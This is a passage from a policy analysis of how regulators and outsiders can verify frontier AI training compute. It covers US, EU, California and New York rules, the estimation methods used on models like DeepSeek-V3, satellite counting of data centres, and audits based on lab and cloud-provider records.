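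The details of the framework are also secret. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It was still unpublished more than two months later, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers. It could include a request for training compute without anyone outside the government and the labs knowing.

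Some observers doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models on 12 June, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes reports of a milder request to OpenAI to stagger the release, starting with a smaller group of users. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". If these critics are right, the government has considerable power over when a model is released, but the published order gives it no figure for how much compute went into that model.

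The Federation of American Scientists has called for a stronger version of the order. Its article *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to trust institutions' claims about AI when verifiable evidence could support them. This argument applies equally to the government's secret tests and the labs' statements.

Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 29 September 2026, did not bring back the old reporting duties, since it leaves existing statutes and regulations unchanged. The order mostly changes terminology, directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence", as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). For now, the new term uses the existing statutory definition of AI,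 which describes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions and does not mention compute. The order also starts work on a new definition for Congress to consider.

The administration presented this order together with an industry accord. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

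### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses the compute threshold that the federal government had abandoned. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Under the law, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

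These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report certain dangers or violations, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

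None of the required documents has to include a training compute figure. A company decides for itself whether its model exceeds 10^26 operations, and if it concludes that the model does not, it has nothing to file. The attorney general could challenge that conclusion, but would first need a reason to suspect it. This self-assessment hardly matters for companies like Anthropic or OpenAI, which are clearly covered, but it matters more for a company close to the threshold, or for a claim that a particular model used less compute than it appears to have.

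The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains that under the law's general approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The report notes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. It identifies the choice of which companies to cover as an important part of implementing the law. That choice depends partly on a number that companies do not have to disclose.

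New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute to train. It also covered models distilled from such models at a compute cost of more than $5 million, which would have included some small but capable ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law, with 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue as the main criteria. Developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also followed California's model, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues.

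Congress could still override these laws. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily pre-empt certain state laws. Outsiders would lose little information about compute, since the states don't collect the figures, but pre-emption could remove the protection for whistleblowers and the ban on misleading statements.

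### Is compute worth regulating?

This effort makes sense only if people can learn something useful about a model from its training compute. Erben and colleagues argue that they can, because more compute has generally meant more capable models. A lab can also estimate compute before training, when there is no model to test. Third parties such as cloud companies might be able to verify the figure without seeing a lab's methods. Compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold places the burden on companies that can afford it.

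In the best-known criticism, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments chose their thresholds without much justification. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that outperformed the older Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Llama was trained on more data, about 15 trillion tokens to Falcon's 3.5 trillion, but the standard formula still puts its training compute at about a fifth of Falcon's (7.2 × 10^23 FLOP versus 3.8 × 10^24).

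Hooker also points out that developers can improve a model without much more training, for example by letting it use tools or spend longer on each answer. Researchers can use compute to estimate how well a model will predict text, but not which dangerous abilities will appear or when. Hooker would prefer thresholds that change as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

Erben and colleagues accept most of these facts. They write that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, partly because of synthetic data and models that reason at length before they answer. The European Commission likewise calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. But Erben and colleagues think every other measure available before release does worse. They propose using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, rather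 than to mark a fixed level of danger, and say regulators should review it regularly.

This is a good answer to the objection that compute is a poor measure of risk, because a filter can be crude if better tests follow, but it deals less well with efficiency gains. If methods improve threefold each year, as in the example from Anthropic's policy, after three years a lab needs only a 27th of the compute to reach the same performance. A model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026. It would fall even further below a threshold that rises with the frontier than below the current one. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the concern is the most advanced model or any model that can do a certain kind of harm.

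Verification also matters more when a threshold covers only the top 10 or 20 models. A regulator can apply a fixed threshold to each model separately, but to rank models it needs comparable figures from every leading lab, including labs that sell nothing in its territory. One false figure can move another company's model in or out of the group.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers rather than particular models, which would avoid part of the difficulty. California's revenue test partly follows this approach. Revenue is easier to check than compute because accountants already audit it, but it is weak evidence of whether a company is training a dangerous model. A well-funded lab with no products could have almost no revenue and a very large cluster.

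The table compares the rules, with New York's in its amended form.

| Rule | Threshold | Who receives reports | Power to check | Known use on compute figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission, through the AI Office | Can demand records, evaluate the model and impose fines | The Commission doesn't have to announce its requests |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked in January 2025) | 10^26 operations for models; 10^20 operations per second for clusters | Commerce Department | Inspection powers under the Defense Production Act | The department required reports from early 2024; the order's revocation ended the scheme |
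| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark; no compute figure | NSA and other federal agencies, voluntarily | Access to the model for up to 30 days | The order does not call for compute figures |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | The public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal risks | Attorney general can seek penalties | Companies don't have to file a compute figure |
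| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The public; the new state office for incidents | State oversight and penalties | Not yet in force |

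## What can outsiders work out without the lab's help?

None of these laws makes a lab publish its training compute, so most public figures are outsiders' estimates. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026), a December article for the research website Our World in Data, charts the training compute of notable AI models since 1950. Most of the points are indirect estimates by Epoch AI, which the article warns can be off by a factor of 30 or more. A summary of the article, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026), adds that half of the models are missing from the chart because researchers can't estimate their compute. Most of the missing models are frontier models. None of the leading models has a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even a rough estimate.

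### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,700 models, according to its *AI scaling*. If a developer hasn't stated a model's training compute, Epoch AI prefers to estimate it by counting operations from the model's parameters and training data, because estimating it from the hardware usually requires a guess about utilisation.

Its estimate for ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, shows how the hardware method works. The developer said that training took roughly 2,500 days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip, but not which number format it used. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, which gives a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and 30% utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

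2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation, the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22.

Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by how much it had to guess. If utilisation is the only unknown, the estimate still counts as "confident", because utilisation in large language model runs rarely falls far outside 30% to 50%. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for one week on one V100, but its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for AI arithmetic. Those details could change the estimate by a factor of four, and ambiguity like that can move an estimate into the "likely" grade. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is "speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training.

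The factor of 30 in the Our World in Data article is the margin of error for speculative estimates, the weakest grade, not for typical ones. It is a 90% interval, so about one in ten speculative estimates should be off by more than that.

### DeepSeek-V3

The best test of these methods is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The company published enough detail for outsiders to use both formulas, and many people didn't believe the result.

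DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with export rules, with the same computing power but slower connections between chips. Counting from the model:

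6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The chip-hours come to 9.6 × 10^9 seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That is 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10^14, well within the normal range. The dates also fit, since the run would take 54 days on 2,048 chips and the report says pretraining took less than two months.

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice the 16-bit peak. Measured against the 8-bit peak, utilisation was only 17%. The number of operations stays the same, but the higher peak makes the check weaker. If DeepSeek had claimed just 1 million chip-hours, that would imply 92% of the 16-bit peak, which nobody would believe, but only 46% of the 8-bit peak, which looks ordinary. Because the run mixed number formats, the realistic limit is somewhere between the two peaks, and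 an outsider would struggle to say exactly where.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* made the same calculation and got 23% of the 8-bit peak, because it assumed a slower version of the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports that each chip achieved 3.85 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 38.9% of its 16-bit peak, which suggests that DeepSeek used the faster version.

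The engineers' paper allows a second check. It gives a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens per day on 2,048 chips, and at that speed 14.8 trillion tokens would again take 54 days. But it puts the compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion from the standard formula, which leaves out attention. It also reports a higher utilisation of 43.7%, which counts all comparisons between tokens, including those between a token and later ones hidden from the model. The table shows what each way of counting implies for the whole of pretraining.

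| Way of counting | FLOP per token | Total FLOP | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula, no attention | 222 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 35% | 17% |
| Attention to earlier tokens only | 250 billion | 3.7 × 10^24 | 39% | 19% |
| Full attention grid | 280 billion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 44% | 22% |

All three rows describe the same 54 days on the same chips. The gap of about 25% between the lowest and highest totals comes entirely from how attention is counted.

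This agreement doesn't confirm the token count or the chip-hours, which DeepSeek reported itself. If DeepSeek had really used 29.6 trillion tokens and 5.3 million chip-hours, and had halved both numbers in its report, the implied utilisation would still be 35%. Outsiders can check the parameter count, because DeepSeek published the model. Epoch AI used the dimensions in the model's configuration file to confirm that about 653 billion of the 671 billion parameters belong to the experts, the parts of the model that are active for only some tokens.

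The main argument against such a deception is that the published numbers are unremarkable. Epoch AI considers 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of this scale and the chip-hours, if anything, high for this design. It found "no evidence they are underreporting costs". That seems right, although a company that reported half the true figure for both wouldn't have left such evidence either.

### The six-million-dollar model

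The public argument was about the cost of training, which DeepSeek's report puts at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The hours include 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Nvidia and Broadcom lost a combined $800 billion in market value in one day, NBC New York reported.

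Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that the headline figure was wrong. They compared it to treating the cost of one item on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including less powerful versions, and estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total.

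These figures don't contradict DeepSeek's. Its report states that the $5.576 million covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a design to see what difference it makes. Many readers had mistaken this amount for the cost of being able to do such a run. SemiAnalysis disputed that interpretation, but did not show that the run used more chip-hours than DeepSeek reported.

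The agreement between the two formulas doesn't show how the two companies used the rest of their chips, which is the more interesting question for verification. SemiAnalysis estimates that about 20,000 of the companies' chips were H800s or H100s, and the V3 run needed roughly a tenth of these. The others could have completed nearly nine more runs of the same size in the same 54 days. SemiAnalysis says the companies used their chips for trading, research and serving customers as well as training.

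Outsiders have a harder time estimating compute when a lab publishes less, as happened with R1. DeepSeek's original paper on R1 did not state the model's training compute, so Epoch AI estimated it. From the paper's graphs, it took the number of training steps, about 8,000, and the average length of an answer, about 4,000 tokens. For the number of answers per step, it assumed the same setup as in DeepSeek's earlier work, which used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. These figures imply about 2.1 trillion generated tokens and 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the main phase of reinforcement learning, a little under a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. If DeepSeek used only 512 questions per step, the estimate falls by half.

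Epoch AI then tested whether this was plausible. At DeepSeek's list price for V3 output, 2 trillion tokens would have cost at most $2.2 million. At DeepSeek's serving speed for R1, generating the answers would have taken seven or eight days. These checks don't establish how many answers DeepSeek generated, but they make it unlikely that R1's reinforcement learning was secretly much larger than V3's pretraining.

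Patel and colleagues think DeepSeek deliberately left out R1's compute because the figure would have revealed how many chips it had, but they offer no direct evidence of this motive. They also allege that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. If so, even a perfect count of DeepSeek's own chip-hours would miss the computing done on OpenAI's chips. Similarly, DeepSeek distilled V3 from R1, so a count of V3's chip-hours alone would miss the compute used for R1.

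### Working backwards from performance

When a developer publishes almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can start estimating its training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. It collects the scores of many models with known training compute on many benchmarks, and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then reads off the compute that matches this model's score on each curve, and combines the results with anything known about the developer's hardware. To test the curves, it leaves out some of the known results and checks whether the estimates remain reasonable.

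Estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores works tolerably well within one family of models that share the same methods, but it can fail badly across families. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B took around twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but scores significantly worse. Estimating V3's compute from a curve through the Llama 3 models would therefore have given more than twice the figure that its published inputs support. Epoch AI attributes the difference mainly to V3's better design.

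Outsiders can learn something about a model's effective compute from its test scores, but they can't convert that into training compute without knowing the efficiency multiplier. Suppose a new model performs as well as one trained with 10^27 FLOP using methods from two years ago. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency improves fourfold per year, and say that Amodei argues for as much as tenfold. Over two years, these rates give multipliers of 16 and 100. The new model's training compute would then be 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the slower rate, which is far above the European threshold, or 10^25 FLOP at the faster rate, which is equal to it.

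Epoch AI can narrow the range by fitting its curves only to models with similar efficiency. For leading models from 2024, it fitted them to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. This is sensible, but it requires assuming how efficient a lab's model is, which is the hardest thing to check from outside because outsiders can't distinguish a large secret improvement in methods from more chips.

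These estimates also cannot test a lab's efficiency claims, because they already assume a level of efficiency. Dividing performance by the estimated compute mostly returns that assumption. Epoch AI itself advises leaving such estimates out of any study of how benchmark scores relate to compute.

### Counting chips from orbit

Outsiders can also look for the computers instead of studying the model. Large AI data centres give off so much heat that they need rows of cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calls this equipment hard to hide. Researchers can count the cooling units in satellite images, measure their fans and estimate how much electricity the computers inside consume. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds building permits and company disclosures to the images. Epoch AI's researchers told TechSpot that the cooling estimate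 can vary by as much as a factor of two depending on fan speed.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied the method to a campus in Inner Mongolia. They found four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling and excluded others with few cooling towers, which were unlikely to house powerful AI chips. Using their cooling model, they estimated 286 megawatts of power for the computers in the four buildings. They looked for signs that the buildings were in use, such as what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred "ghosts" of moving fans. One of the four showed no such signs, so they left it out of the operating total.

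Converting the site's megawatts into a number of chips requires knowing which chips are inside, and images can't show that. The researchers inferred the mix from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming four months between sale and use, and arrived at about 113,000 chips in operation. These would have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, the researchers calculated that the site would account for 11% of Huawei's stock of its main AI chip, which is plausible. The check is not independent, though, because the chip mix and the stock figure come from the same sales estimates.

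Those sales figures are estimates too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compiles them from earnings reports, analysts and news coverage, and most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident in the figures for Nvidia, which has disclosed shipments of its recent chips, and least confident in those for Amazon's own chips. Chips may also sit unused for months after they are sold. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, so an inventory can be badly out of date after a year.

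Electricity records are another source, but they cover the whole building. Epoch AI estimates that a site's total power use is 20% to 50% higher than what its computers use, because of cooling and other overheads. A site drawing 300 megawatts from the grid would therefore have 200 to 250 megawatts for computing.

Others may find this work hard to repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that SemiAnalysis sells its data centre model privately, while Epoch AI publishes its method without explaining in detail how to analyse the images.

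### Why capacity is only an upper bound

Suppose someone used all of Horinger's operating chips for a single training run. At 40% utilisation and the H100's 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, 90 days would give:

81,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) = 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Because the number of chips is uncertain, the estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26, and 8-bit arithmetic could double it. The same capacity could instead have produced about 75 models the size of DeepSeek-V3, or no new models at all, since the campus probably serves many users.

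An upper bound can show that a lab has exaggerated. If a company claimed a 10^28 FLOP run at Horinger over those 90 days, the images would refute it. But regulators mostly worry about understatement, which an upper bound can't reveal, because a lab with a huge data centre may really have done only a small run. Patel and colleagues observe that AI labs generally own many more chips than they use for any one run, partly because it is hard to gather them in one place. The bound for a single site also fails if the lab trains across several sites or rents chips elsewhere.

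Outsiders often don't know who is using a data centre. In *Google Omaha*, an entry in its directory of data centres, Epoch AI estimates that the Nebraska site has the computing power of 199,000 H100s, but it labels the listing of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". Global sales figures are even less useful for estimating any one lab's compute, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

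Outsiders can miss small clusters. The whole DeepSeek-V3 cluster needed about 3 megawatts, roughly a hundredth of Horinger's capacity, according to Epoch AI's power formula and assuming that an H800 draws 700 watts like an H100. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, Barten and Koopmanschap (2026) estimate that inspectors could probably find capacity as small as the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, provided that nobody actively conceals it. They conclude that a pause in AI development looks enforceable as long as dangerous training runs need more than that.

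This conclusion is weaker if a cluster can run for a long time. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could repeat V3's pretraining in under ten days, pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and pass California's 10^26 in less than ten months. Parties to an agreement that relied on finding clusters of that size would therefore also have to consider how long a smaller one could run unnoticed.

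Satellite images are least useful for checking a promise like Anthropic's to delay pretraining its next model. Moving fans show that a building is operating, but the chips inside could be training a model, running small experiments or answering customers' questions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a self-reported snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. It also announces a plan to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data so that they can monitor such figures.

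## What can a lab's records and its cloud provider's records establish?

An auditor with access to a lab's records doesn't have to guess utilisation or estimate computing capacity by counting cooling fans. But nearly all of these records come from the lab being audited. If the lab rents its chips, its cloud provider holds a second set of records.

### Auditing a single run

The lab in the first example trained a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 20,000 chips for 52 days. It claims a total of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

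The auditor first needs a list of the jobs that belong to the model under the applicable counting rule. Erben and colleagues suggest that labs provide diagrams of how data moves between training phases, a formula for each phase, and the records behind it. Without these, an auditor could check the pretraining carefully and never learn of a large reinforcement learning phase.

An auditor can next check the chip-hours against logs from the cluster's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. These logs record when each job started and stopped and which chips it used. For the example run, they should add up to about 25 million chip-hours. Complete logs from every chip are unwieldy for the largest clusters, since with 100,000 chips some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes. Erben and colleagues would therefore let labs submit averages. An auditor who accepts averages should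 still ask for the full logs from a few randomly chosen days, because an average is much easier to invent than a detailed log.

To convert chip-hours into FLOP, the auditor needs the number format and the utilisation. If a chip trains one model with 16-bit numbers while it serves another with 8-bit numbers, the auditor can't separate the two workloads using the standard utilisation reading. Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format in use, which has the highest peak speed, so that any error overstates the total. In the example, assuming 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would double the result to 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

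How the lab calculated its utilisation also matters. Labs usually multiply the tokens processed per second by the FLOP needed per token, then divide by the chips' combined peak speed. If the auditor puts that percentage into the hardware formula, the chips and hours cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens, so the two methods of estimating compute agree whatever token count the lab supplied.

A real second measurement has to come from the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud providers could support AI regulation, explains that chips contain counters for events such as executed instructions. Without counter readings, the auditor can still check whether the implied utilisation is plausible, as Epoch AI did for DeepSeek-V3.

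The auditor can count the parameters in the finished model and use software called a FLOP profiler to find how many of them are active for each token. The number of training tokens is harder to confirm because the finished model contains no record of it, so the auditor has to rely on the training logs and on the copies of the model that the lab saved during training.

Energy and payment records provide a further check. Scaled up to 20,000 chips, Epoch AI's power estimate for DeepSeek's cluster comes to about 30 megawatts, which would use about 37 million kilowatt-hours over the 52 days. Renting the chips for that time would cost $50 million at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. These records are useful mainly because an electricity supplier or a landlord has its own copy.

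They are less useful for measuring compute precisely. Heim and colleagues note that power consumption does not rise in proportion to a chip's performance, although calibrating for a particular chip helps. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a start-up aims to estimate an H100's compute from its power draw with an error of at most 10%.

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware method because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a lab's methods. But chip-hours don't show which technique the chips were used for. If a counting rule excludes some kinds of work, the lab may have to run that work on separate chips so that an auditor can subtract it. They therefore advise against excluding specific techniques, although their own counting rule excludes synthetic data generation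 and so has the same problem.

### The concordance check

Erben and colleagues would require labs to report a total from each method, so the regulator could compare them. They suggest treating totals that differ by more than a factor of 10 as evidence of non-compliance. The limit is generous because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of 2. Across 23 estimates in Epoch AI's data, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4.

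A limit of 10 would let a dishonest lab hide much of its compute. Suppose the lab in the example reports the true 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from the model but leaves out three quarters of its chip-hours. The hardware method would then give 0.9 × 10^25, which differs by only a factor of 4 and so falls within the limit. The European Commission lets companies choose their method, so the lab could submit just the lower figure and claim to be under the threshold of 10^25.

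An annex to the study makes this harder by combining the two estimates into their harmonic mean, an average that lies closer to the smaller number:

2 × 3.6 × 0.9 ÷ (3.6 + 0.9) = 1.44, or 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the threshold, but the lab could bring the average just below it by cutting its hardware figure slightly further, to 0.58 × 10^25. The gap would then be 6.2, well within the limit of 10. With one honest figure and one false one, a lab could get a run of up to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP under the European threshold without exceeding that limit.

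A stricter limit would be reasonable for an auditor who has the records, because they don't need to guess any inputs. For DeepSeek-V3, where the information was nearly complete, different ways of counting attention changed the compute total by only about 25%. A regulator could continue to treat a gap of a factor of 10 as evidence of a violation, but ask for the underlying records whenever the gap exceeds, say, a factor of 1.5.

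A lab can satisfy any limit on the gap between the two compute estimates by falsifying its token count and training time by the same factor. For example, it could report 3.75 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion and 13 days instead of 52. Both methods would then give 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

To catch this, the regulator needs evidence that the lab didn't supply. Erben and colleagues suggest a third estimate, based on the energy used in training. A 13-day run would have used about 9 million kilowatt-hours, leaving the lab to explain the other 28 million on its electricity bill. The supplier's bill would be better evidence than the energy figure in the lab's documentation.

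Employees are another source of evidence, since falsifying records consistently would probably take help from both engineers and accountants. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's protection for whistleblowers to people who report violations of the Act. Erben and colleagues would want a protection programme to cover employees of cloud providers as well as labs.

The lab might have a good explanation for the extra electricity, though. If it has 100,000 chips, it can say that the missing 39 days of computing went to serving customers. An auditor who is allowed to examine only the declared run cannot check that.

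### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud providers keep records to bill customers and maintain their machines. The table summarises what Heim and colleagues found from interviews, privacy policies and other public information.

| Records | Examples | What they help to establish | Can a customer distort them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting the chips | Yes, a customer can fake many of them |
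| Billing data | Type of hardware, hours of use | Amount and likely kind of computing | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster readings | Power use, traffic between machines | Amount and kind of computing | Yes, but probably at some cost in speed |
| Machine readings | Activity of chips and their memory | Amount and kind of computing | Yes, but probably at some cost in speed |
| Code and data | Training program, settings, training text | Details of the run | Providers normally can't inspect them |

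Billing data is the most useful record for checking a lab's chip-hours because the provider has its own commercial reasons to get it right. If the lab's logs show 6 million chip-hours and the provider charged for 25 million, the lab has to explain the difference. An auditor should get the figure directly from the provider, as financial auditors do when they ask a bank to confirm a company's balance.

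In the next step, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting, the provider multiplies the number of chips a customer rented by their peak speed, the rental time and an assumed utilisation. The result, called a compute budget, is the total compute the customer could have used for all its work, so it is an upper bound on the compute used in any single training run.

An upper bound on compute is enough to show that a small customer didn't cross the European threshold on the chips it rented. Even using 8-bit numbers at 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, a company that rented 1,000 H100s for 90 days could have performed at most about 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

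For large customers, the bound rules out much less. If the lab in the example rented its 20,000 chips for 90 days, it could have used 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is enough for the declared run plus 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP of experiments, or for a single run about 1.7 times as large as the one it reported.

Readings from the chips give the cloud provider a better utilisation figure than an assumed one, so it can estimate how much computing the customer did, not just how much it could have done. This estimate is still an upper bound on the training run's compute, since the customer may have used some of that computing for other work.

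### Telling training from other work

To narrow the estimate further, the provider has to work out what the chips were doing. Heim and colleagues list several signs of a large training run: tens of thousands of chips work together at a fairly constant rate, they exchange data in characteristic patterns, and little data passes between the cluster and the internet. In six interviews, commercial providers said they often already collect such information to improve their services.

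Software can learn to recognise these patterns. The study cites a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. It identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten model designs a job used. That is encouraging, but a regulator would ask a slightly different question, which is whether a job was training a model or doing something else. Researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, so real customers' jobs would probably be more varied.

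Even 95% accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large jobs in a year, and 10 of them are training runs that the regulator should know about. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would probably flag nine or ten of these, along with about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six reports to the regulator would be false alarms.

Heim and colleagues suggest using the classifier to check what customers say. Anyone renting enough hardware to train a frontier model would declare what it is for, and the provider would follow up if the readings didn't match the declaration or the classifier's result was inconclusive. This seems much more practical than automatic reporting, because few customers rent that much hardware and most of the 50 innocent ones could explain themselves quickly.

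Reinforcement learning makes it harder for a provider to tell training from serving. According to the 2024 paper, providers could probably recognise large pretraining and serving jobs. But in reinforcement learning a model writes millions of practice answers, which takes much the same computation as answering customers. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, writing these answers took three quarters of the compute. The best clue may be network traffic, since answers for customers leave the cluster and practice answers can stay inside.

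### Customer identification

Checking cloud customers' identities can help identify undeclared training runs. Banks already do such checks, called "know your customer", to prevent money laundering. A cloud provider would find out which company is renting a very large cluster, who ultimately owns the company and what it intends to do with the chips. Under the scheme Erben and colleagues describe, a regulator could consult this information if it suspected that a company was selling an undeclared model in Europe, or could require providers to report such cases themselves.

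Since a determined customer can fake a name and address, Heim and colleagues recommend more thorough checks for the largest rentals. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on high-risk clients, and a cloud provider could afford to do the same for the few customers that rent enough chips to train a frontier model. Heim and colleagues also argue for checking domestic customers, whom the American rule proposed in 2024 would have left out.

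Identification gives the regulator a list of companies that have the means to do a large training run, so it can ask them whether they did one. The list alone doesn't show that any of them did.

### Split runs, shared interests and borders

A lab can avoid a provider's attention by dividing its work among several providers. Suppose the lab in the example trains for 13 days with each of four providers, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider would see about 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the European threshold, although the whole run would use four times as much. Heim and colleagues compare this with "structuring" in finance, where criminals split a large payment into smaller ones that banks don't have to report.

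Each provider would still see 20,000 chips working at a rate that reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 15 days, which is suspicious even if the customer leaves after 13. The study therefore recommends that providers monitor the rate of computing as well as the total, and suggests that they share information with one another while protecting customers' privacy. Seferis and Fist base the conclusion in their title, *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, on what they consider realistic assumptions about cloud providers' capabilities.

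Cloud records are much weaker evidence when the provider and the lab have the same interests. Google trains models in its own data centres, and OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon, when Heim and colleagues wrote. They warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both benefit from rapid progress. They propose more outside scrutiny in these cases, whistleblower schemes and, in the longer term, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

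If a lab owns its data centre, no cloud provider holds a second set of records. The auditor would have to turn to the companies that sold the chips and supplied the electricity. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring chip sellers to disclose large transactions, which would at least show how many chips a company had bought.

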